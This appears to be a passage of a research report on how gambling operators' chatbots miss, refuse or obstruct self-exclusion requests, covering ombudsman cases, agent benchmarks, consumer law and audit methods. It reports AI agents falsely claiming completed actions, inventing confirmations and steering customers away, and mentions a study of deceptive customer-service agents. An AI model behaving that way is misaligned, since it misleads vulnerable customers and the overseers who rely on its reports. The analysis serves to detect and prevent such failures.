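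The effort needed to override the software also affects how often reviewers do it. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but they also changed fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy barely changed. The extra step would be harmless in a task where both mistakes are equally serious. In self-exclusion, avoiding some wrong changes would not make up for missing more errors, so any extra form or written justification should be required for upholding a refusal. No experiment cited here tested that arrangement.

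Staff also face pressures that no screen design will remove. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Protecting staff who override the software, as the Platform Work Directive does, would help.

There is little evidence on whether training helps reviewers. In the CV experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but the test did not teach them how a particular system fails. Beck and colleagues gave everyone a tutorial and kept the rules on screen, and participants still missed most of the errors that required applying those rules. The ICO's hiring manager had also learned to review every score.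 Nobody seems to have tested whether training helps staff recognise self-exclusion requests that a chatbot has misread.

Choosing the right reviewers may matter as much as training them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. The researchers also expected people to trust the system more if its first three suggestions were right, but found no such effect. This is in tension with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Planting a few errors at the start of a shift may therefore not be a reliable way to keep reviewers alert.

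### Does review matter even if it corrects little?

Defenders of human review reply that it has other purposes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues list several reasons for keeping people in decisions, including accountability and reasoning that others can challenge. Many people also dislike being judged by a machine. In a survey cited by the ICO, 91% of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input.

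The argument from dignity is a strong one in gambling. A customer who has written that she can't stop deserves an answer from somebody who has read her message, even if the refusal turns out to be right. But an employee who closes her case without opening the conversation doesn't give her that. Some customers may also be ashamed and would rather use a form that works than talk to a sympathetic stranger.

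The need to explain a refusal is a weaker reason for human review, because software that keeps proper records can explain a refusal by itself, as in the payday example. The reviewer becomes useful when the customer replies that the explanation does not address their objection.

Defenders and sceptics disagree most directly about accountability. If a named reviewer has the power to exclude the customer and puts their reasons on file, the customer and the regulator have somebody to question. Without that power, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame for the software, as Green warned.

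Customers get these benefits only if someone reads their case. In the first row of the table, ten customers get a hearing, and the other 90 get neither a hearing nor a correction. An operator that values review for the sake of dignity therefore has the same reason to read every refusal as one that only wants to reduce its errors.

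## Why do chatbots miss or refuse valid requests?

A chatbot can miss or refuse a self-exclusion request at several points before a reviewer sees it. The exchanges below are invented because operators do not appear to publish their own failures. The real complaints beside them are mostly about banks whose customers had asked for help to stop gambling. In several of these complaints, human staff made a mistake that a chatbot might also make.

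### Indirect wording

A chatbot can miss a request for self-exclusion when the options it offers don't include one. For example, a customer might write, "I can't keep doing this." The chatbot apologises and asks whether she needs help with a deposit, a withdrawal or a bet. She picks "withdrawal" because she wants her money back, and the chatbot sends her a guide to payment times.

Her message does not mention gambling or exclusion, so software that assigns each message to a listed task has few cues for matching it to self-exclusion. A language model is more likely to interpret the message correctly, but it still needs instructions for handling messages that might be requests. If the operator has given it tools for payments and none for self-exclusion, its reply will probably be about payments.

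In March 2025, Miss A, a customer of the bank Chase, asked in its in-app chat whether it could delete the gambling transactions from her statement. She said she had spent a large amount on gambling and did not want it to show. Chase replied, correctly, that it couldn't delete them. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276547*, the ombudsman accepted that her message may not have made a gambling problem clear, but thought Chase should have asked more questions in response.

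In May she told Chase that she had self-excluded through GAMSTOP, but Chase did not apply a gambling block until 24 September. It refunded £523.63 of her losses from late May onwards. The ombudsman ordered Chase to pay £100 for distress on top of the £100 it had already paid, but ordered no further refund because she would probably have gambled through another bank.

### Account closure instead of self-exclusion

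Another customer writes, "Close my account, I've had enough." The chatbot treats this as an ordinary account closure and tells him he can reopen the account whenever he likes by logging in, which he does on Friday.

Customers often ask to close their account when they want to be locked out, because they don't know that the two are different. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5410051*, a Revolut customer who described himself as "a recovering gambling addict" asked whether the company could remove its cryptocurrency feature or whether he should close his account. Another Revolut customer, Miss H, first asked to close her account in late May 2025, after her gambling had been increasing since April. Revolut told her how to close it but did not pick up on the gambling. Her later closure requests met an automated reply about her balance.

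### A failed identity check

A chatbot can refuse a valid self-exclusion request because the customer fails an identity check. For example, a customer types, "Block me from everything, permanently," and the chatbot asks for her date of birth and postcode. She moved last month and gives her new postcode, so the chatbot replies, "Those details don't match our records. For your security, I can't make changes to this account." She is still logged in and can still bet, which she did a minute earlier without an identity check.

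Some reasonable checks still lead people to abandon their requests. After opening her account in 2023, Miss H told Revolut in its chat that someone else had opened it and made the gambling payments. Revolut asked her to verify her identity so that it could investigate, but according to the Financial Ombudsman Service she did not proceed. The check was reasonable because Revolut could hardly have investigated a fraud report without knowing who was making it.

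### A false statement that the block is in place

A customer writes, "Please exclude me for a year," and the chatbot replies, "You are now self-excluded for 12 months," although no system has recorded the exclusion.

A language model produces a likely reply to the conversation so far. Because a confirmation is a likely reply to a polite request, a chatbot may confirm a self-exclusion that does not exist.

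A true statement about a block can also mislead if it leaves out what the block does not cover. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6006670* upheld a complaint against Revolut because the company should have made clearer how an account block would affect the customer's spending. The customer believed that a properly enforced block and an offer of support would have changed the outcome.

### Who is liable for what a chatbot says?

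The best-known case on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said the reduction was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

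Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the passenger. The tribunal found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger did not have to check one part of the website against another. He received C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

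The decision is a useful answer to an operator that blames its chatbot or the chatbot's supplier, because the reasoning does not depend on air travel. It does not bind courts in Europe, or even other courts in Canada.

A gambler who received a false confirmation would find it harder to prove her loss than the passenger, who could point to the difference between two fares. She has to show that she relied on the confirmation, for example by not registering with GAMSTOP, and that the operator's mistake caused the losses that followed. The operator will reply that she chose to bet. The Revolut decisions on that argument differ. Miss H recovered most of her gambling payments, while another customer, Mrs M, recovered none.

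If the customer asks for a year's exclusion and the operator's chatbot accepts, she may do better to argue that she and the operator have made a self-exclusion agreement, even though no system recorded it. If that argument succeeded in Great Britain, the operator would have to close her account and refuse her bets. No court seems to have considered this argument.

### A retention offer

A customer writes, "I've lost £900 this week and I want to stop." The chatbot replies, "Sorry to hear you've had a bad run! Here's a £20 free bet to turn things around."

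This can happen without anyone intending to exploit him. Many companies try to keep customers who threaten to leave, and their software may treat "I want to stop" as a sign of dissatisfaction and pass the message to the system that sends offers. In most businesses this would be harmless.

The Canadian claims mentioned earlier, which are disputed and have not been tried, describe something similar. However, the key offer came in an email from a company representative, and the reported allegations do not mention a chatbot. The claimant, whom the broadcaster CBC identified only as Joseph, is a legal professional from Ontario. According to Tech Times UK, he is seeking C$50,000 from Bally Bet and C$25,000 from Betano.

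The offer of ice-hockey tickets followed a complaint that Joseph says he made to Bally Bet in September 2025. By early November, he says, his gambling losses were approaching C$250,000. He asked Bally Bet to close his account and self-excluded, but promotional offers continued for another two days. He also says he had taken four three-month breaks from Bally Bet, and that after each one the company reinstated his account and the marketing resumed.

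Ontario's gambling regulator investigated Joseph's complaint but has not published its findings.

### A loop with no exit

A customer writes to a chatbot, "I need to speak to someone about my gambling." It offers her three articles on safer play. She types "a person please", and it replies, "I didn't quite get that. Choose a topic from the menu." The menu has no option for reaching a person. After two more attempts, she closes the chat.

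Customers can also repeat themselves without getting help when people staff the chat. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4962699*, a Revolut customer spent months trying to recover payments. He explained repeatedly in the chat that they were linked to gambling websites and asked for a member of staff to call him, but nobody did. Revolut maintained that his account had shown no signs of vulnerability, but the ombudsman read the chat history and disagreed.

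### Did a chatbot answer the Revolut customers?

The Revolut ruling that attracted most attention was about Mr H, the customer who wanted a permanent block on the cryptocurrency feature. Payment Expert's *Revolut fine raises questions over bank gambling safeguards* calls the £400 a fine in its headline, but it was compensation to Mr H. The ombudsman cannot fine a company or order it to change its systems.

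Revolut first sent Mr H information about its gambling block, which does not stop cryptocurrency transactions. He asked for the welfare team but got the cryptocurrency team, which told him that a permanent block was impossible. When he asked about closing the account, Revolut said that he could reopen it immediately. Yet Revolut does not give new accounts to people whose previous accounts it chose to close, so it could have shut him out by closing the account itself. The Financial Ombudsman Service was "at a loss" as to why Revolut had not done this.

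The decision does not mention a chatbot. Some of the replies read like standard text, but staff also send standard text, so the ruling is evidence of a poor support process but not of a chatbot failure. The source of Miss H's automated replies is just as unclear.

The clearest evidence that a customer dealt with a chatbot is in Mrs M's case, Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5979358*. On 24 July 2025 she told Revolut that she no longer wanted a card or any way to reactivate one. A "chat assistant" explained how to terminate the card and said that she could reactivate it for 30 days, a period that could not be shortened. She then disclosed her gambling problem, asked for someone who would help, and reached a "live agent". The decision distinguishes the "chat assistant" from the "live agent", which suggests that the assistant was software.

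The live agent recorded her vulnerability but gave her the same answer about the 30 days. She reactivated the card on 26 July and gambled with it. When she contacted Revolut again on 2 August, another agent managed to permanently cancel the physical card, and two days later an agent did the same for a virtual one. To do this, Revolut had to mark the cards as expired or compromised, which was outside its normal practice.

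The assistant and the first agent had both described Revolut's standard procedure accurately, but neither looked for a way around it. The ombudsman awarded £200 for that but did not refund Mrs M's losses, partly because she had switched off the gambling block and had an account elsewhere that she could have used.

### How well do AI agents follow the rules?

No published benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) seems to cover self-exclusion. The closest ones test AI agents, language models that can look up records and take actions, in other kinds of customer service.

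*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes two kinds of task in τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark. In some, the customer wants something the written policy forbids and the agent must refuse, while in others the agent must correctly carry out a permitted change. An agent that refused everyone could pass many tasks of the first kind, so the overall score does not measure how often an agent refuses valid requests.

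*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Another language model played the customer. The study checked separately whether the agent achieved the right result and whether it followed the required process, such as giving a legally required notice before filing a bank dispute.

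| Model | Right result | Right result and right process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The agents achieved the right result in 69.3% of the 840 attempts, but they both achieved it and followed the process in only 13.8%. The second figure is so low partly because a single failed requirement, however minor, made the whole process count as failed. The first figure matters more for self-exclusion. An agent that excludes a customer but does not mention blocking software has broken a rule, but the customer is still protected from that operator. The nearest equivalent to a wrongful refusal is the 30.7% of attempts in which the customer did not get the right result.

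That percentage cannot be applied to gambling, because results differed so much between sectors. The agents got the right result in 94.3% of banking attempts and 13.6% of healthcare ones. Yu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to recheck some of the grading but did not test it as an agent, so the table probably understates what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

It is also hard to measure whether an agent followed a policy. In CXBench, the grading model agreed with a human expert on 88.3% of 120 conversations, but the researchers had used those conversations to develop the grader. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports much worse results on τ²-bench. The automated evaluators scored between 0.595 and 0.672 on a weighted measure of agreement with human labels, below the 0.688 they would have scored by assuming that the agent always complied. People did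 not agree reliably either, with raw agreement between 0.65 and 0.74. An operator should therefore be cautious about a supplier's claim that its chatbot is "95% compliant", especially if another language model graded it.

### Would the same request succeed twice?

A chatbot may recognise a request once and miss the same request the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of their two benchmarks simulated airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks in it that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

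The consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 because its outcome is predictable, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Every model had a low average score across the tasks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when only the wording changed. The newest models generally handled rewording a little better. This weakness matters for self-exclusion because customers have no standard way to ask for it.

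Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A member of staff who sees the output first may catch a failure, but nobody is there to do so when a customer deals with a chatbot alone.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often deployed gambling chatbots fail. Operators rarely disclose which model they use or what instructions they give it, and some chatbots may not use a language model at all. An operator could also build a narrow system that opens the self-exclusion form at the slightest hint, and it could outperform any general agent in these tests. But failures could be more common in practice, because simulated customers usually persist until the task is over, while a real customer may leave after one bad reply.

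### How do language models respond to gambling problems?

*Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* is the closest study of what models tell people with gambling problems. It tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with nine messages based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a screening questionnaire. Twenty-three treatment professionals compared the answers without knowing which model had written them.

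The professionals slightly preferred Llama, which received more votes on seven of the nine messages. They found strengths in the answers, but also long-windedness, easily misunderstood language, and encouragement to continue gambling. The votes measured only which answer they preferred, so they can't be used to estimate how often either model gave a dangerous one. Both models were general assistants that could not have excluded anyone from gambling.

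A gambling operator's chatbot may be more likely to miss valid requests because its conversations are often about betting from the start. *A.I. Bots Show Signs of Gambling Addiction, Lack of User Protection*, an article by the treatment provider Birches Health, says that earlier betting talk in a chat can weaken a model's response to signs of harm. It also reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards work better in short, common exchanges. If that holds for operators' chatbots, a customer who asks about odds for twenty minutes and then says that she can't stop is more likely to get a bad answer than one who says so at the start.

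Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report a larger test of seven chatbots in ten European countries in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*. Three quarters of the replies recommended casinos without a European licence. But the reporters asked for casinos, so the test does not show how the chatbots would answer someone asking for help to stop gambling.

### What happens when operators count closed chats?

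Companies often judge a support chatbot by the share of conversations it closes without staff, which the industry calls containment. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a customer who gives up and closes the chat counts as a success on this measure.

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations, 20 of which are indirect requests for self-exclusion, and closes the other 980 without help from staff. If it passes all 20 requests to staff, its closure rate is 98%. If it sends all 20 customers a guide to payment times and they leave, the rate is 100%. A developer who adjusts the software to raise the rate could make the chatbot worse at handling self-exclusion requests without looking at one.

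The gambling industry's own suppliers also make this criticism. Mulligan (2026) writes in *Resolution revolution*, an advertising feature for the support company Raphie, that companies too often measure automation by whether an enquiry reaches a human rather than whether the automation solves the problem. Raphie has an interest in making this point because it sells an alternative, but the point is sound.

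Closing a chat without staff can serve a customer well, as when software excludes her within a minute of her request. But the closure rate counts that chat the same way as one in which the customer gave up. For a gambling operator, this mistake is also profitable in the short term, because the customer who gave up can still bet. There is no public evidence that an operator has deliberately tuned its chatbot to exploit this.

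### Is there a right to reach a person?

Under the GDPR, a customer can request human intervention after a solely automated decision. Some newer consumer laws let customers reach a person even when no decision has been made. That would help a customer whose request the chatbot missed, since she wouldn't have to know or argue that software had decided anything.

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The new rules cover banks in the EU but not betting companies, because they are part of the Consumer Rights Directive, which excludes gambling contracts. A customer who asks her bank for a gambling block because she can't stop gambling would seem to have a justified case. The directive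 does not apply in the UK, so it would not have helped the Revolut customers above.

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service is broader. It requires the companies it covers to provide a person when a customer asks for one, and bars them from using an answering machine or similar technology as their only channel. It covers certain essential services and large companies in other sectors, including those with at least 250 employees. It therefore appears to cover Spain's biggest gambling operators, but may not cover smaller ones. Companies have a year to adapt, until late December 2026, so the law has not yet been enforced.

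New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules against customer-service "doom loops" on 20 October 2026. According to Brinsa, the rules would make it a deceptive practice for a business to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong answers. A business that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to break the rule unless it could show otherwise. Reaching a person should take a single step, such as typing "agent", and if nobody is free, the business could offer a callback or another form of contact.

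The proposal targets businesses generally, so it could cover a betting company with customers in the city, though it does not seem to have been written with gambling in mind. It would have no force in Europe. Its treatment of wrong answers is the most useful part for self-exclusion, because a customer who asks for help and keeps receiving payment guides is getting wrong answers.

None of these laws guarantees that the person who answers can do anything.

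## How can an operator find and prevent wrongful refusals?

Missing a self-exclusion request usually does far more harm than pausing the account of a customer who never made one. An operator can therefore let software accept a request on its own but involve staff in every refusal. If it is unclear what a customer wants, the software can stop deposits and bets immediately, ask the customer to confirm, and pass the chat to a member of staff.

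Nobody seems to have published a trial of this design in gambling. Research on other systems supports some of its parts, and the rest is inference from the cases and experiments described so far.

### How sure must the software be?

Suppose that a missed request costs the customer £400 on average, and that a mistaken pause costs £20 in lost play and annoyance. If *p* is the probability that a message is a self-exclusion request, pausing the account is the cheaper choice whenever

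*p* × £400 > (1 − *p*) × £20

This gives *p* > 20/420, or about 4.8%. Both amounts are invented, but the threshold would reach 50% only if the two mistakes cost the same. Software that picks the more likely of two meanings in effect uses a 50% threshold, so it will miss many real requests.

The low threshold applies only to the pause. A mistaken self-exclusion does much more harm than a mistaken pause because it normally lasts at least six months in Great Britain, so the software should impose one only after the customer confirms it.

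A chat that contains a possible request and ends without an exclusion, a pause or a handover to staff counts as a refusal too.

The Gambling Commission's *Remote time-out facility* provision, a licence condition, already requires British operators to offer breaks of 24 hours, one week, one month or any other period the customer reasonably requests, up to six weeks. So a customer who asks to be shut out "until payday" can have almost exactly that. The software could start the time-out at once and then offer her a six-month exclusion instead.

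If the customer confirms the exclusion, no staff need to be involved. If she replies that the software misunderstood her, a person should read the chat before lifting the pause, because she may have wanted the exclusion ten minutes earlier and changed her mind. If she doesn't reply, the pause should stay until somebody has tried to reach her.

The pause should stop deposits and new bets but leave withdrawals open. The Gambling Commission expressly rules out letting excluded customers bet money they can't withdraw. Leaving withdrawals open also makes a mistaken pause less likely to have a significant effect under Article 22.

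### Objections to blocking first

Customers could block themselves by accident. For example, someone who writes "I'm done with this stupid game" may only want to switch to a different slot machine.

Germany has accepted that risk. Licensed gambling sites there must show a button that excludes the customer for 24 hours, and about 44,000 people a month have used it since May 2024, according to SBC News' *German self-exclusions hit 350,000 four years after federal regulation* (2025). Wildz Group's help page *What does a 24-hour OASIS block mean* tells customers that the block applies even if they pressed the button by accident, and that nobody can reverse it. The published figures don't show how many presses were accidental. Unlike someone who deliberately presses a button, a customer whose chat message triggers a pause may not expect it, which is a reason to let staff lift the pause early.

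Someone could also request an exclusion on another person's account, so GAMSTOP checks identity first. Its *Terms of Use* requires a person registering to answer questions from the credit agency TransUnion or supply a photo and an identity document. If neither check works, its *Online Privacy Policy* requires the person to send official documents to the contact centre before using the service. The *Terms of Use* also forbids registering someone else without authority. Exclusions generally start within 24 hours.

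Checking identity first is sensible for a bar that covers every licensed site for at least six months, but it leaves some people free to gamble while they look for their passport. An operator can pause the account first and check identity afterwards, because its pause is short and affects only its own sites. Someone logged in to another person's account could already do more harm than pausing it, for example by betting away the balance. If the request comes from an unknown email address, the operator can pause the account and send a text to the registered phone number. Someone might still send false requests repeatedly, for example before every poker tournament, so after one proven false request the operator could require the person to log in to make the next one.

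The objection about staffing is partly right, since people have to read the doubtful chats and decide every refusal. But accepting a request takes no staff time, and doubtful cases can wait until morning because of the pause.

The worry that customers will hide their feelings is harder to answer. If they hear that mentioning a bad week locks the account, some who need help may stop mentioning it. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping mistaken pauses short and telling customers how to end them, but no evidence cited here shows how large the effect would be.

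### Testing before launch

The rule that the chatbot may not refuse a request on its own doesn't help a customer whose request it fails to recognise. An operator therefore needs a series of checks, starting before the chatbot goes into use.

The test messages should not come only from developers, who tend to write what they expect the chatbot to understand. Phone calls and emails to staff are a better source because those requests never passed through the chatbot. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) explains that when later stages of a system see only the items a first filter picks out, a test on those items gives little information about the relevant ones the filter missed, because the two groups may differ.

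They also offer a way to test whether the software recognises reworded requests. The operator takes a fair sample of real requests, generates variants of each by a method chosen in advance, and counts how many variants the software misses. If it draws one random variant for each of 300 requests and the software recognises all 300, the operator can be 97.5% confident that the software misses no more than about 1.2% of such variants. A stricter version counts a request as failed if the software misses any of its variants. Both results apply only to the kinds of rewording the operator included, so a test with paraphrases doesn't show how well the software handles spelling mistakes.

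The variants should therefore include slang, typing errors, messages that mix two languages, and requests that arrive after twenty minutes of chat about odds. Native speakers of each language the chatbot offers should write their own messages, since translations often keep the phrasing of the original. These recommendations are inferences, because no published test seems to compare how chatbots handle self-exclusion requests in different languages. The operator should also run each message several times, because Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents behave inconsistently.

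Whoever grades the tests has to read the whole conversation, because a chatbot can recognise a request and still obstruct it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes useful grading instructions for customer-service agents. The grader lists every factual claim the agent made and compares it with the company's policy. Telling a customer that something she is owed is unavailable counts as a false claim, as does inventing a fee, deadline, required step or technical limitation.

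Under those instructions, steering the customer elsewhere, persisting and leaving things out do not count as false claims. For self-exclusion, they should count as failures too, because a chatbot can offer a free bet to somebody who wants to stop without saying anything untrue.

### Checking the account instead of the chat

The chatbot's report that it has excluded a customer is poor evidence that it did so. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that reported sending a message, uploading a file or completing a booking when they had not done so. In one travel task, the agent then created real calendar entries for a reservation it had never seen confirmed.

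Checking reports of completion against the system's records removes nearly all false ones. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), one set of runs without this check produced 21 false reports of completion. When a report counted only if the system's records confirmed it at that moment, one false report got through in 56 runs. When the check continued until the task's deadline, none did. The tasks did not involve gambling, but the method carries over easily because an exclusion is also a database entry.

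The safest arrangement is for the account system, rather than the chatbot, to send a fixed confirmation once it has recorded the exclusion and a test deposit has failed. The operator should repeat the check a day later, when the register has updated, and again after two days, by which time the customer's name must be off the marketing lists.

A member of staff who reviews and approves a self-exclusion chat needs to see the account as well as the conversation. In one attempt at a task in *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a title, when it had only asked another department to do so. In another attempt, it wrote correctly that the release was under way. A reviewer approved both statements, but could not have known from the wording whether anyone had done the work.

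The operator could also catch older faults by checking each day whether anyone under exclusion had placed a bet the previous day. A simple database query can do this without AI. The Independent reports that a self-exclusion fault at the bookmaker 888 went undetected for so long that customers deposited £3.5 million and gambled for over 13 months. The resulting penalty package, which also covered other failings, was just under £8 million.

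The query works only if the operator can link a customer's accounts. At SkyBet, 736 self-excluded customers opened and used duplicate accounts, according to Bdaily's *SkyBet handed £1m penalty after failing to protect vulnerable consumers* (2018). Comparing card numbers and devices as well as names would find more duplicates.

### Finding the requests that the chatbot missed

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 chats in a month, and 300 of them contain a self-exclusion request. It correctly flags 291 of those 300 chats and wrongly flags 100 others, for a total of 391. The nine requests it misses are among the 9,609 chats it doesn't flag.

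This chatbot classified 98.9% of the 10,000 chats correctly, but one that never recognised a request would still be right 97% of the time. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show the same problem with real data in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on about 1.7 million comments. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic ones.

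The operator can run a second, highly sensitive detector over the 9,609 unflagged chats. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support system with such a checker, which is instructed to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer unsupported claims. A person must review what it flags before anyone acts on it. The checker also assesses whether the questions customers were asked were justified, including requests for unnecessary identifying details. An operator could adapt this to find customers who gave up at an identity check.

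Suppose the second detector marks 400 chats, and eight of the nine missed requests are among them. Staff then read 50 chats for each missed request they find. The first detector missed 3% of all requests and the second missed one in nine of those, so together they miss 3% × 1/9, or one request in 300.

As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show, the second detector's usefulness depends on the share it catches of the requests the first one missed. If the operator builds both on the same language model with similar instructions, the second might also recognise 97% of all requests and still miss the same nine. A detector built on a different model, or one that also uses data on deposits and repeated visits to the account-closure page, is more likely to miss different requests.

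### Who reads the flagged chats, and how well?

About 74% of the chats that the chatbot flagged contained a real request, so pausing all 391 accounts at once is justified. Doing so would mistakenly pause the accounts of 100 of the 9,700 customers who asked for nothing, or about 1%.

Only 2% of the second detector's 400 chats contain a request. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so pausing all of those accounts would do more harm than good on the invented costs. Reading the chats is still worthwhile. If a chat takes two minutes to read and staff time costs £30 an hour, each reading costs £1 and prevents an expected loss of up to £8. The saving depends on how soon somebody reads the chat, so the detector should run within minutes of the customer's last message, not at the end of the month. Chats that score well above the threshold can trigger a pause straight away.

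Staff will also overlook some requests, especially if 98 of every 100 chats contain none. Experiments on other tasks suggest that staff do better if they see the customer's words without the software's label and later learn whether they were right. The operator can measure how many requests they catch by mixing in, say, 20 old chats known to contain one. If staff find 14, they are catching about 70%, and would find five or six of the eight requests in the pile.

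This resembles the practical test of human oversight that Langer and colleagues describe. They suggest testing people only where a checklist gives no clear result, but for self-exclusion the test takes little enough work to run every month.

### What a random audit can and can't show

Staff who read only the flagged chats can't tell how many requests went unflagged, even if they judge every flagged chat correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, whatever labels staff give the flagged chats, every unflagged chat could still be a missed request. Staff can rule that out only by reading some of the unflagged chats.

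Suppose that the operator has no second detector and staff read 500 of the 9,609 unflagged chats at random. The probability that they come across at least one of the nine missed requests is

1 − (1 − 9/9,609)^500 ≈ 37%

If reviewers never read the same chat twice, the audit has a 38% chance of finding at least one of the chatbot's misses. More often than not it finds none, and a manager might conclude that the chatbot misses nothing.

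An audit that finds no missed requests only puts an upper limit on how many there are. If staff read *n* unflagged chats and find no requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of missed requests in the unflagged pile is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For a sample of 500, the limit is just under 0.6%, or about 57 chats in the pile. This assumes that readers never overlook a request. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to about 0.85%, or 82 chats.

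Larger audits are more likely to find misses, but staff would have to read about 2,700 chats for a 95% chance of finding even one of the nine. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that any valid audit needs a sample roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses it has to rule out, so halving that number roughly doubles the reading.

| Method | Chats read | Missed requests found, on average | Chats read per request found |
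|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 500 | 0.5 | 1,068 |
| Second detector | 400 | 8 | 50 |

The table assumes that readers recognise every request they see. The second detector finds far more missed requests than a random audit, with less reading. On these figures, the audit doesn't pay for itself, since each reading costs £1 and prevents an expected loss of about 37p. It is still useful for measurement, because without it the operator can't know whether the second detector found eight of nine missed requests or eight of ninety.

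Two refinements make audits more efficient. Wei and colleagues grouped unflagged comments by a classifier's score, took a small trial sample from each group, and then sampled more heavily where the results varied most. In their simulation, the best version needed up to half as much labelling as a random sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide what each sampled comment contains. *SemReuse* (2026), which deals with database searches, adds that when the results are bad, the audit should go through the score groups in an order fixed beforehand until it reaches its target or has read everything.

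If an operator uses the misses it finds to improve the chatbot, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version. A chatbot adjusted to recognise those messages will do well on them, however it performs on others.

In the example, staff read the chatbot's 100 false alarms, the second detector's 400 chats and a random 500. This is a tenth of all chats and takes about 33 hours a month at two minutes each. Staff outside the chatbot team should do the random audit, since the chatbot's developers have an interest in a clean result. The regulator can also require an outside audit. The Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) reports that it ordered one after failings that included breaches of money-laundering rules and a system that did not identify a player as at risk.

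### Working back from complaints

As a last check, whenever someone self-excludes, complains about gambling losses or appears on a register, the operator can search that person's earlier chats for a request it missed. This search would have found Miss H's repeated requests to close her Revolut account, for example. It takes little work and finds the customers who suffered the longest delays. It misses those who gave up altogether, so the operator shouldn't use it to estimate how many requests the chatbot misses.

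Customers may also take their evidence to the regulator. In *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP*, the Gambling Commission asks to hear from people who have evidence of operators breaking the rules, and says it uses this information to build cases.

The support for these checks is uneven.

| Part of the process | Published support |
|---|---|
| Accepting alone, never refusing alone | No trial found; the German 24-hour button is the nearest working example |
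| Tests with varied wordings | A statistical method from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari |
| Tests in several languages | None found for self-exclusion |
| Confirmation from the account system | Experiments on other tasks in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* |
| Over-sensitive second detector | In use in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, but without figures for gambling |
| Staff reading of flagged chats | Experiments with reviewers on other tasks |
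| Random audit of unflagged chats | Mathematical proof, plus a simulation by Wei and colleagues |
| Tracing of later complaints | None found; inferred from the Revolut cases |

### Four measures to track

The missed-request rate is the share of all valid requests that the chatbot failed to recognise. In the example, it is nine in 300, or 3%. The operator never knows the true figure, so it should report the missed requests it found together with the upper limit from the random audit. It should also report the rate separately for each language, because a good result in English could hide a bad one in Polish.

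Time to block runs from the customer's first message containing a self-exclusion request until the account stops accepting bets. Measuring from when the software recognises the request would leave out the delay caused by any earlier request it missed. An average would be misleading because hundreds of blocks within a minute can hide one that took five months, so the operator should track the median and the slowest cases.

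The operator can also measure how much money customers lose before the block, over the same period. One customer can dominate this measure, so the operator should report the largest loss separately. AOL's *Gambling operator fined £500,000 after customer loses £1m in 24 hours* (2018) reports that one Rank Group customer lost £1 million in a day. Unlike the rate of chats closed without staff, this measure gets worse when a customer gives up and keeps betting.

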